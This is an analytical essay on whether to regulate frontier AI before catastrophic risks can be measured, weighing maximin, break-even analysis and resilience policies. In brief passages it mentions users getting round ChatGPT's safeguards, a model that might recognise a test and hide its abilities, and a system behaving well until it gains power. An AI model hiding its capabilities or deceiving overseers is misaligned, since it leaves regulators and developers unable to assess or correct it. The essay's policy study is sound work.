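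This weakens the example more than it weakens the case for early regulation. Mueller accepts that people can anticipate problems up to three or four years ahead. The Morris worm came thirteen years after 1975, well outside that limit. The preamble of the Advanced Models Act predicts that models will help with weapons "within a few years", which may well fall inside it. Mueller would still object to the Act, because he thinks regulators should deal with particular applications, such as flight control, and not with models in general.

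### How a mistaken rule survives

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) argues that legislatures rarely correct mistakes in a statute quickly, because people and companies organise themselves around it once it exists. Slow correction makes the mistakes matter more. On this view, if the test in the Advanced Models Act turned out to measure the wrong thing, the legislature would probably be slow to replace it.

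By then, companies have spent money on compliance by hiring staff, building testing laboratories and signing contracts with auditors, who now have a business to protect. Much of that money is gone even if the Act is repealed, so the companies have less to gain from repeal than they had from stopping the bill.

The largest companies may even prefer to keep the test. If it costs $5 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 25% for a newcomer with sales of $20 million. Cochrane thinks AI developers have a particular reason to want such protection, because they spend enormous sums on models that rivals soon overtake. Regulators also rely on these companies for technical advice. Dickinson cites California's 2018 privacy law, which legislators rushed through to head off a ballot measure. Lobbyists helped soften it, and large companies could absorb its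 costs more easily than small ones, though Dickinson accepts that it gave users meaningful new rights.

Meanwhile, the agency that runs the test has its own reasons for caution. The public will blame its officials for a dangerous model that they let through, but hardly anyone will notice a useful model that they delayed. Dickinson sees the same imbalance at the US Food and Drug Administration, where patients harmed by an approved drug are visible and patients who die waiting for one are not. (The people saved by a good rule are just as hard to count, which he doesn't mention.)

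Once a mistaken assumption is in law, repealing it needs a majority, and the people who would benefit are scattered and include some who never started the companies they would have founded. If the agency tries to revise the test itself, it has to produce analyses, take public comments and prepare for lawsuits. ICLE notes that no market mechanism removes an unsuccessful rule in the way that customers abandon an unsuccessful product.

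California's furniture rule shows how long a mistake in law can last, although the rule responded to fires that were already killing people, not to a forecast. From 1975, the state required the foam in furniture to withstand a small flame, and manufacturers complied by adding flame retardants. Dickinson and Frazier describe how the rule became in effect a national standard and harmed people's health in ways that were understood only later. California did not replace the test until 2013.

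### Hacking, gene-splicing and the ozone layer

Three early rules, made with different amounts of knowledge, turned out very differently.

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, when computers were unfamiliar and the worry was hackers breaking into government systems. The Act made it a crime to access such computers without authorisation or to "exceed authorized access". In 1996, Congress extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. Once most office workers used these computers, prosecutors could argue that an employee who checked personal email against company policy had committed a federal crime. Courts disagreed about this for years. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that people do not violate the Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to see.

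*Law Proofing the Future* presents the Act as a warning against technology-specific laws, but the example fits poorly with Dickinson's own remedy. The problem came from broad wording, which he generally prefers, and the courts took 25 years from the 1996 amendment to fix it. A compute threshold is precise, so it would be less likely to cause that problem, though it would be more likely to miss dangerous models.

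Early rules on gene-splicing worked out better. In 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could escape and cause disease. After a conference at Asilomar, California, the National Institutes of Health (the main American funder of medical research) issued guidelines in 1976. They banned some experiments and required laboratories to contain others according to the supposed risk. Researchers then found evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a strain that causes epidemics, and looser guidelines took effect in January 1979.

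So a rule made with almost no knowledge lasted less than three years in its original form. The agency could amend its guidelines without an act of Congress, and the scientists burdened by them were organised enough to press for changes. The feared epidemics never came, but this doesn't show whether the original caution was justified, because the danger may have been exaggerated or the precautions may have worked.

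The ozone treaty is the best-known success. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported severe seasonal ozone losses over Antarctica in 1985. Researchers were still debating the cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main gases by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, the parties agreed to stop using them altogether by 2000, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering.

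The original Montreal Protocol did contain a mistake, since halving CFCs was not enough. But it also required regular scientific reviews and let governments tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty, so they could correct the mistake within three years. The treaty is at least one exception to Dickinson's claim that the history of technology is not a record of disasters narrowly averted by preemptive laws. However, its negotiators had advantages that AI lawmakers lack, including a chemical theory that linked particular gases to particular damage and instruments that could measure the damage.

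### What happens if lawmakers wait

Delaying rules also creates groups with an interest in opposing them, as in the Collingridge dilemma. Dickinson's theory of lobbying, in which small groups with a lot to lose outweigh a scattered public, implies the same. An industry that has grown rich without rules will resist even good ones, as tobacco companies did.

A temporary absence of rules can persist as long as many rules do, as the critics' own model of patience shows. In 2004, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from making safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft, unless a serious incident occurred, so that the industry could gain experience first. Congress first set the ban to expire in 2012 but has extended it several times, most recently to 2028. ICLE calls the ban a success and wrongly says that it ran until 2023. There may be good reasons for the extensions,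 since few people have flown.

The space law also differs from waiting on AI because it postponed rules only for people who chose the danger. Passengers had to receive written warnings and consent to the risk. Congress kept rules set in advance to protect the general public, and the agency went on licensing launches and enforcing safety standards. The victims of an AI-assisted pandemic would almost all be people who had not chosen the risk.

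Lawmakers can foresee some gaps in general law. Dickinson concedes that when a driverless car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, nobody may be able to say whether the code, the training data or an interaction between systems was at fault. Courts could hold the manufacturer liable without proof of fault, presume it was negligent unless it proves otherwise, or leave the loss with the victim, who might have insurance. These are reasonable answers for car crashes, but after a pandemic there might be no solvent defendant to sue. Dickinson and Frazier themselves allow for targeted, temporary statutes where "truly novel, systemic risks emerge", which is close to what supporters of laws against AI catastrophes want.

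In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, Salib (2025) answers critics of SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Frazier and others had complained that the bills used vague terms, that state officials lacked the resources to enforce the bills, and that compliance would burden smaller developers most. Salib, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, thinks these criticisms are largely correct but would apply to almost any law.

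He also thinks the two bills dealt with them fairly well. The version of RAISE then awaiting the governor's signature covered only developers that spent at least $100 million on training, which few start-ups do. Those developers would have to publish a safety plan and take "appropriate" precautions against unreasonable risks of disasters that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. This is a good answer to the knowledge problem, because developers would choose the precautions themselves and legislators did not have to guess which would work. The legislators used a standard, as Dickinson recommends, but applied it before any harm occurred.

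Salib also argues that critics should reject such a bill only if they can describe a better one and have reason to expect Congress to pass it. This is less convincing as a reply to the entrenchment objection, since a flawed first law might make the better one harder to pass. He answers that Congress could override state laws if bad ones multiplied. When he wrote, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban a few weeks later. Congress may therefore be less willing to override state laws than his argument requires.

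### Expiry dates and narrow drafting

If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want them to plan for their own mistakes by using sunset and sunrise clauses. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the law's supporters have to show that it works. A sunrise clause delays a law until a condition is met, such as the agency having staff who can judge a developer's tests. Dickinson and Frazier also want each law to require a later review of its effects, with the reviewer, the measures and the consequences settled in advance. For example, the Advanced Models Act might take effect only once independent scientists had validated its weapons test, and lapse four years later unless a review found that it had reduced the risk.

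These provisions have drawbacks. A company may put off spending on safety if the duty could expire in four years. Every renewal gives lobbyists another chance to weaken the law, and a deadlocked legislature could let a good law lapse just as the danger arrived. Opponents could also use a sunrise clause to stop a law from ever starting, by refusing to fund the agency. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that legislators will rethink a law, as the repeated extensions of the spaceflight ban suggest. Dickinson and Frazier are themselves pessimistic about American legislatures, because voters reward visible action and a legislator who revises a law can appear to be backtracking.

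A narrow law, such as one that covers a single technique or level of compute, restricts less, but developers can quickly outgrow it or design around it. A broader law lasts longer but may come to cover conduct that nobody meant to forbid, as the hacking law did. An expiry date can limit the damage in either case, as long as the legislature reconsiders the law when the date arrives.

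## The case for regulating before a severe risk can be measured

At the start of his 2024 essay, Tokson imagines a government agency whose scientists are studying a new technology. They report a substantial risk of enormous harm to the public but can't put a precise number on it. Tokson asks whether the agency should do nothing, and says that only the most radical libertarian would wait for an exact figure. The comparison makes his case look slightly stronger than it is, because most of his imaginary scientists think the technology is likely to be remarkably dangerous, whereas the typical AI expert thinks extinction by AI is unlikely.

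His article with Arbel and Lin gives the full argument. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports a regulation if its benefits exceed its costs, which is hard to judge when nobody knows the probabilities. Arbel and colleagues point out that a sceptic who dismisses AI's future harms because nobody can predict them should, for the same reason, dismiss the cures and economic growth that AI might bring. They recommend maximin instead, which compares policies only by their worst outcomes.

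### From precaution to the Anti-Catastrophe Principle

Maximin is one way to make the precautionary principle more exact. The term "precautionary principle" covers a family of principles under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to withhold protective measures. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes a weak version, which holds that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction, from a strong version, which treats uncertainty about a serious harm as itself a reason to act. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges governments to regulate AI to guard against the risk of extinction. They accept that lawyers still debate what the principle requires.

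The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised the strong version of the precautionary principle for years. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he argued that most decisions carry risks on all sides, so anyone who took precautions against all of them could neither act nor refrain from acting. For example, a regulator who blocks a new drug because it might harm patients also harms the patients the drug would have cured.

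In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) later proposed a narrower replacement, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which covers only catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In those cases, regulators might do best to identify the worst outcomes and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. Arbel and colleagues apply this principle to AI. They also quote Richard Posner, a judge known for economic analysis of law, though Posner asked only for "serious consideration" of more effort at prevention.

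*Maximin* (Sunstein 2020), the article that Arbel and colleagues cite most on this point, supports them only in part. Sunstein calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy because it is likely to make people worse off, but he allows four exceptions. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give the same answer, because the worst outcome is either fairly likely or so bad that even a small chance of it outweighs the cost of prevention. The third covers risks for which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The fourth is deep uncertainty, on which Arbel and colleagues mainly rely.

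### Testing AI against the conditions for maximin

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates why maximin can be attractive with a choice between two options. Option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot. Option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B seems sensible. But you might well choose A if you knew it paid out 99.99999% of the time, or if B's prize were much smaller than A's.

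John Rawls had already stated conditions of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he described maximin as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Gardiner turned them into a precautionary principle in 2006 and added one of his own. Sunstein sets out both versions in a 2024 essay, *We simply do not know*. Put together, they allow maximin when:

1. nobody can give reliable probabilities;
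2. the chooser cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
3. the other options could have outcomes that one can hardly accept; and
4. the threat is realistic.

AI meets condition 1 fairly well, and the critics have supplied most of the evidence. When Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction carry no information, they describe the situation for which Rawls designed maximin. Tokson weakens his own case by also defending the estimates. He can hold both positions only if the estimates are good enough to establish a real risk but too rough to calculate with. Sunstein calls this middle ground bounded uncertainty and thinks regulators face it much more often than complete ignorance. If legislators knew that the chance of disaster lay between 1% and 5%, they would not need maximin. They could check whether a regulation was worthwhile at both ends of the range.

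Some economists deny that deep uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know those probabilities.

Condition 3 is easy to satisfy, since few outcomes are less acceptable than an engineered pandemic or human extinction. Condition 4 is harder, because someone has to decide what counts as realistic without using a probability. The expert warnings that Arbel and colleagues rely on are some evidence, but one of Gardiner's own examples gives reason for caution. He thought that genetically modified crops met the conditions as well as climate change did. Sunstein now considers that example badly out of date and notes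 that strict rules on such crops could have deprived very poor people of cheap food. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions even about the environment, and instead recommends a set of precautionary practices borrowed from navigation.

Condition 2 is the hardest to meet. Arbel and colleagues list earlier diagnosis of disease, personalised medicine and better prediction of natural disasters among AI's benefits, so they can hardly claim that the public cares little about these benefits. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst outcomes would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

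But whether the condition holds depends on the rule. The Advanced Models Act would sacrifice little if its test took a few weeks and most models passed. Arbel and colleagues discuss some measures that would sacrifice far more. They say they don't want to ban AI research, yet they suggest that companies might need official approval before developing any new system, and that highly autonomous AI is well suited to precautionary regulation or prohibition.

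This makes maximin look redundant. If a precaution means giving up almost nothing, everyone would take it anyway, and if it means giving up a great deal, condition 2 fails and Rawls's argument no longer supports it. Sunstein replies that regulators can still make a rough comparison without probabilities, by considering how much worse the worst outcome is than the alternative and what they would give up to avoid it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. A regulator following strict maximin chooses the first, giving up five points in the best case to save one in the worst. That may be wise if the point saved is somebody's life, but it is foolish if each point is worth a dollar.

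### Rules that reduce a risk without removing it

The economist John Harsanyi (1975) made the best-known objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, a reply to Rawls. In his example, someone living in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that requires a flight. Maximin recommends the tedious job, however safe the airline, because the plane might crash. Harsanyi concluded that the rule leads to absurd decisions.

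Defenders can answer that airlines' safety records are well known, so condition 1 fails and nobody should use maximin to choose the job. That is a fair reply to the example, but it doesn't address the related problem that most AI rules would reduce the risk of a catastrophe without eliminating it.

Suppose a legislature is deciding whether to pass the Advanced Models Act. Without the Act, the worst outcome is a pandemic. With it, the worst outcome is slightly worse, because a model that passed the test could cause the same pandemic and developers would also have spent money on testing. Under strict maximin, the legislature should therefore not pass the Act, even if it would make a pandemic much less likely. Maximin favours only measures that eliminate the possibility of the catastrophe or make it smaller. Tokson writes that under maximin a regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful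 catastrophic risk, but maximin gives no weight to making a catastrophe less likely.

Buchak's theory comes closer to what he needs. She wants decision-makers to give extra weight to worse outcomes while still counting the better ones. Her example is a student choosing between law school and music school. Success as a lawyer has a value of 1 and a probability of 99%, success as a musician has a value of 10 and a probability of 10%, and failure at either has a value of 0. The expected values are 0.99 for law and 1 for music, so music scores slightly higher. A cautious student might instead weight success by the square of its probability, which gives law about 0.98 and music only 0.1.

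Buchak thinks that a wide but not unlimited range of attitudes to risk is reasonable. For example, a student with a 98% chance of success in music would be too timid if she still chose law. When we decide for other people, Buchak argues, we should presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, unless we know otherwise. She concludes that governments should accept large costs to reduce even a fairly small risk of climate disaster. The same argument could support regulating AI. Unlike maximin, her theory counts lowering the probability of a disaster as a benefit, and it can also rule out a precaution that costs too much.

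*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better based on aversion to risk than on aversion to unknown probabilities. If so, a legislature could take precautions without claiming complete ignorance, by using its best rough estimate and giving the disaster more weight. But this would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to basing restrictions on such an estimate at all.

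### Why unpredictability can favour early rules

Critics see the unpredictability of AI as a reason to wait, but Anderljung and colleagues see it as a reason to check models before anyone can use them. They report sudden gains in arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledge that other researchers dispute this reading of the evidence. Abilities can also surface after release, even when the model itself hasn't changed. For instance, users discovered that models solved problems better when told to reason step by step, and a model with a calculator or a search engine can do things that it could not do alone.

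A regulator who supervises only particular uses of AI, such as in medical devices or power stations, may learn that a model has a dangerous ability only after someone misuses it. By then, it may be too late to restrict access. When Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023, it gave the model's files only to approved researchers, but within a week other people had posted them on several websites. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that developers should test for dangerous abilities before release.

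The evidence Anderljung and colleagues present also weakens their remedy, because a test before release will miss any abilities that emerge only when the public starts using a model. They admit that nobody can test for everything, and they want developers to repeat the risk assessment whenever important new information appears. That helps when a company runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw or restrict it, but it doesn't help much once the company has published the model's files.

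*Why we should regulate AI before development*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, goes further and calls on governments to define systems that are too risky to build and to demand guarantees of safety before development begins. It notes that users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite thorough testing. A sufficiently advanced model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, and thieves might steal a dangerous model that its developer had decided not to release.

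An accident at OpenAI gives some support to monitoring AI models during training as well as at release. Arbel and colleagues describe how a programming error reversed the sign of the reward in one training run, so that the model learned to produce whatever human raters liked least. The raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Nobody was harmed, but a similar error might have taught the wrong behavior to a model with more dangerous abilities before anyone noticed.

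Even so, the earlier a government intervenes, the more it has to forecast. Officials can test an existing model before its release, but to ban development they must predict what a model could do before it is built. If AI is as unpredictable as these writers believe, those predictions will often be wrong. Unpredictability is therefore a better argument for inspecting models at several stages than for deciding in advance which ones to ban.

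There is also a mathematical reason why uncertainty can strengthen the case for precaution. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues showed in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (2014) that greater uncertainty about warming means greater expected damage if damage grows faster than warming. The same reasoning would apply to AI if harm grew faster than capability. Suppose a model is scored on how much it helps attackers, harm equals the square of the score, and the best forecast is 4. If that score is certain, the expected harm is 16. If the score is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the average is still 4, but the expected harm rises to 20.

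- If the forecast is exactly right, the harm is 16.
- If the true score is equally likely to be 2 or 6, the average score is still 4, but the average harm is (4 + 36) ÷ 2, or 20.
- If the true score is equally likely to be 0 or 8, the average harm is 32.

A forecast of danger may be much too high, as critics say, but it may also be much too low, and in this example the two errors don't cancel. Lewandowsky and colleagues were writing about the climate, where scientists have some idea of how damage rises with temperature. Nobody has a comparable curve for AI. Deaths in an epidemic might climb steeply once hospitals were full, but the curve has to flatten eventually because the number of people is finite. AI's benefits might also grow faster than its capabilities, in which case wider uncertainty would raise the expected gains too. The argument supports a rule only if that rule reduces harm in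 the bad cases.

### How likely a disaster must be for a rule to pay

A legislature that cannot estimate the probability of a harm can still work out how high it would have to be for a rule's benefits to justify its costs. Sunstein (2015) recommends this method, called break-even analysis, to test whether a measure would improve welfare when important variables are missing. No probabilities are needed if even the lowest possible benefit exceeds the cost. In an example from his 2024 essay, a regulation should go ahead because it costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. AI is a harder case because the benefits of a rule might be zero.

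Suppose that a disaster would cause a loss L and has a probability p. The expected loss is pL. A rule that removes a share r of the risk saves rpL on average, and if the rule costs c, it pays when rpL is greater than c. Rearranged, it pays when

p > c ÷ (rL).

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a rule costing 1 unit would cut its probability by a fifth. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of the disaster is above 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%. If the disaster were extinction by AI, the rule would be justified at the AI experts' median forecast in the 2022 tournament (3%) but not at the superforecasters' (0.38%).

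Now suppose that the rule imposes a burden of only 0.05 units, as a duty to publish a safety plan might. If it still removed a fifth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 0.025%, and both groups would support it despite their disagreement about extinction. Much of the dispute about forecasts is a dispute about burdensome rules.

The method also makes it harder to oppose the cheap rule while rejecting all such forecasts. People who do both don't have to name a probability, but if they accept the other figures, they are implying that the chance of disaster is below one in 4,000. Some superforecasters would say it is that low, but someone who thinks the probability is unknowable would find that harder to claim.

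But they may not accept the other figures. The share of risk removed is probably the hardest to estimate, and a rule that costs a twentieth as much might also achieve a twentieth as much. It would then remove 1% of the risk, and its break-even probability would again be 0.5%. If the Advanced Models Act cost 1 unit but its test caught so little that it removed only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability would be 100%. So the objection that lawmakers choose the wrong rules can succeed even against someone who is very worried about AI.

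The break-even probability is lower for a more cautious legislature. If a legislature weights good outcomes by the square of their probability, as Buchak's cautious student does, a small chance of disaster counts for almost twice as much as it otherwise would. The break-even probability for the costlier rule then falls from 0.5% to about 0.25%. That is below the superforecasters' median, so a moderately cautious legislature could adopt the rule even if it accepted the sceptics' estimate.

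### Catastrophes on both sides

A rule might itself contribute to a disaster, so its cost may not be the modest and certain sum assumed so far. Arbel and colleagues discuss several ways this could happen.

Regulation might delay cures. Suppose a rule that requires testing lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill 100 million people from 1% to 0.8%. It saves 200,000 lives on average. If the testing also delays a treatment that would save 500,000 people annually, and the delay lasts a year, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents. If the delay is three months, it causes 125,000 deaths and the rule is worth having. These numbers are invented, but they show that the speed of the testing could matter as much as the size of the risk.

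Arbel and colleagues have four answers to the objection about lost benefits. They say many of AI's likely benefits bring harms with them, as when economic growth comes with unemployment, and that regulation needn't stop people from using AI. They think avoiding extinction can justify giving up enormous gains, partly because human life is already very valuable and people will go on inventing things without super-capable AI. They would let governments relax the rules in an emergency, such as an asteroid that only a powerful AI could deflect. They also see a moral duty to choose the safer path, since later generations can always decide to speed up.

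Some of these answers are weaker than others. A cure for cancer brings no obvious harm. Relaxing the rules during an emergency might come too late if the necessary AI took years to build. Arbel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that being slightly better prepared cannot justify avoiding all regulation. Their strongest point is that humanity can recover from delay but not from extinction. That doesn't help the patients who die during the delay, though, and the point is much weaker when the feared disaster is a pandemic that most people would survive, since deaths are irreversible whether the delay or the pandemic causes them.

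A second danger is that careful developers slow down and a less careful rival takes the lead. Arbel and colleagues accept that this could start a race in which even responsible countries cut their safeguards. They reply that leading AI research is concentrated in the United States and China, and to a lesser extent Europe. As of 2024, they write, China and the European Union had been regulating AI more actively than the United States. They add that domestic rules would make an American offer to cooperate more credible, and that the United States could also limit exports of the chips that rivals need.

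This is a reasonable answer to the claim that any American rule gives the lead to a reckless competitor. But it doesn't show that a rival would be careful about catastrophes in particular, since a country can regulate AI heavily for other reasons. In the break-even formula, r has to be the *net* share of risk removed. If a rule removed 30% of the total risk at home but added back 10% by helping a rival, r would be 20%. If it added more risk than it removed, no probability of disaster would justify it.

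Regulation could also concentrate power. Arbel and colleagues count totalitarianism among the dangers of AI, and a government that licensed every powerful system could decide who was allowed to have one, and could allow itself. Their proposals partly guard against this, because they include many kinds of rules and a role for state legislatures as well as the federal government. The worry applies more to licences than to requirements to publish a safety plan or test a system for weapons knowledge. Power could also become concentrated without regulation, if one company came to dominate the market.

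Strict maximin ranks policies by their worst outcomes, so it is little use when extinction is possible both with a rule and without it. The decision then depends on which policy makes extinction less likely, and legislators would have to judge that with the same poor forecasts that led them to maximin. They can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing rules that are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves. Requiring a short test, for example, is unlikely to let a rival take the lead or to give a government control of the industry.

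### Small probabilities and enormous losses

Narayanan and Kapoor express the remaining objection by comparing the case for AI rules to Pascal's wager. As the possible loss grows, the break-even probability falls towards zero. If the loss were 10 billion units instead of 1,000, a rule that cost 1 unit and removed a fifth of the risk would break even at a probability of one in two billion. Estimates of the loss can get that large when they count future generations, and policy would then depend on who could describe the largest disaster.

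Some defenders are open to this objection. Druzin and colleagues, for example, base the legal duty they propose on the size of the possible harm and on general agreement that the risk is "non-zero". This standard is too weak, because nobody can prove that the risk from a new vaccine or a particle accelerator is exactly zero.

The usual defence is that AI risk differs from Pascal's wager because the probability isn't tiny. People buy insurance against losses with a 3%, or even a 0.38%, chance of happening. The defence is sound if the estimates are informative, but a critic who regards them as guesswork won't accept it. Defenders can also limit the size of the loss by counting only people alive today, and the cheaper rule in the earlier example was worthwhile without a loss of billions of units. Another reply is that both regulating and not regulating could lead to enormous losses. If any chance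 of extinction justifies a rule, then a tiny chance that the rule will lead to extinction justifies rejecting it. Once both are counted, the size of the loss no longer decides the matter, and the legislature has to compare the two probabilities.

Sunstein objects to maximin on more practical grounds. He imagines a society that faces ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes with unknown odds, along with many lesser hazards whose odds it knows. Under maximin, it would have to spend heavily on every possible catastrophe. After paying to eliminate even one, it might have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he names AI as an example. But he wants regulators to consider the cost of each precaution.

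Gardiner's condition that a threat be realistic is meant to exclude far-fetched cases, but he doesn't say how to apply it. One workable test is to require a detailed chain of events, with evidence for at least some of the links. The biological weapon in the preamble of the Advanced Models Act passes that test more easily than extinction does. Scientists know that pathogens can cause pandemics, and they can measure whether a model helps an amateur with the steps of making a pathogen. The evidence that a system could escape human control and wipe out humanity is thinner, and the links are harder to test, so a legislature that relied on that threat alone would have less reason to impose a costly rule.

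## Policies meant to be worth having whichever forecast is right

A legislature that distrusts forecasts of catastrophe has options between a costly rule and no rule. It could fund defences that would also help against other dangers, require developers to disclose what they know about their models, or pass a rule whose duties begin only when a particular danger appears. These need less foresight than a licensing system, but each still depends on some prediction.

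### Resilience or nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor develop their earlier call for policies that don't depend on an estimate of the risk. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, while people stay in control of the technology. They mainly recommend building resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

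They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can build or obtain a dangerous capability, for instance through licences or a ban on publishing model files. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and training costs keep falling, so governments would need increasingly strict controls to keep these models scarce. A society that relied on those controls would have little else to protect it once somebody stole a model or trained an equivalent. And if a few companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows.

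Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and call three of them "no regret" policies, which would help whatever happens with AI. These include protecting the free press, bringing technical experts into government and building early-warning systems. The fourth group includes encouraging competition and the release of open models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these measures would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still adopt them, cautiously and ready to change course, so this part of their programme rests on a forecast.

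In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised the essay and agreed that it fits much of the economic evidence so far, but asked what would follow if it was wrong. If AI systems could write their own successors, they might improve too quickly for laws and economies to keep up. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He concluded that AI is abnormal, and that an abnormal technology can compel a government to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

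Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, complaining that he never says which restrictions he has in mind. They consider an intervention more "extraordinary" the more of these features it has:

- it restricts people because of harms that someone expects, and not because of harms that have occurred or that someone has demonstrated;
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm; and
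- it bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency order.

The Advanced Models Act is based on a prediction about weapons, and it restricts developers instead of terrorists, but it goes through the ordinary legislative process. By this standard, it needs more justification than a law against misuse but less than an emergency order.

The test doesn't separate resilience from restriction as neatly as Kapoor and Narayanan need it to. They propose better screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that suppliers can refuse anyone trying to assemble a pathogen. Compulsory screening would also restrict companies that were not to blame for an attack, in order to prevent a pandemic that hasn't happened. The real difference between screening and a ban on open models is that screening would hinder far fewer legitimate users.

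### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons, where nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Nonproliferation was feasible because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting the best ones would delay the spread of their capabilities by only that long. To delay it further, a government would have to control which models anyone could publish.

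The value of a few months depends on what defenders can do in that time. A software company might fix its worst flaws, but a hospital could need years to replace its old computers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. The current lag would grow if the companies that now publish their models stopped doing so, and nobody knows whether they will.

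Their best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, software companies improved their products, issued fixes faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that search for flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they are now used mainly for defence. Defenders have an advantage because they have better access to their own systems.

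This history is encouraging, but it includes a period when attackers had the advantage and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to face a real risk from AI-assisted attacks. Older tools also left most of an attack to a person, whereas a capable model might both find a flaw and exploit it. The argument for open access therefore depends on a forecast that defenders will keep their advantage as models improve.

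In biosecurity, the essay recommends making it harder to turn information into a weapon by screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would work equally well whether an attacker learned the biology from an AI model or a textbook, so they are good policy even if a legislator rejects the preamble of the Advanced Models Act.

### What resilience requires

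Kapoor and Narayanan themselves provide the strongest evidence against relying on resilience. Resilience is much harder to organise than restrictions on a few companies, because it requires a government to pass laws, find money, coordinate agencies and get information quickly to thousands of hospitals and local authorities. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well, and that it had taken no concrete action even on measures both camps support, such as transparency and audits.

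Advocates of resilience reply that nonproliferation without resilience would be worse, because one discovery that made training cheap could defeat the controls while society was unprepared. That is a good reason to start building defences now, but a weaker reason to reject restrictions in the meantime, since a delay of a few months is most valuable to a society that is still preparing.

Resilience also offers less protection if people lose control of an AI system. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters who published the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that better defences can help against some kinds of misuse. But it argues that giving defenders more AI makes matters worse if those systems have harmful aims of their own. The reply also doubts that spreading AI widely would make governments better at responding to surprises. It asks whether a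 government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this danger to become visible early. If a robot sent to buy paperclips broke traffic laws to get there faster, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. That is reasonable for a system that misbehaves openly, but less reassuring about one that behaves well until it has more power. They regard this possibility as an engineering problem that developers can solve, and anyone who relies on resilience alone is trusting that they are right.

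AI Futures Project describes its opponents as roughly "75% allies", and both groups support transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

### Rules that produce evidence

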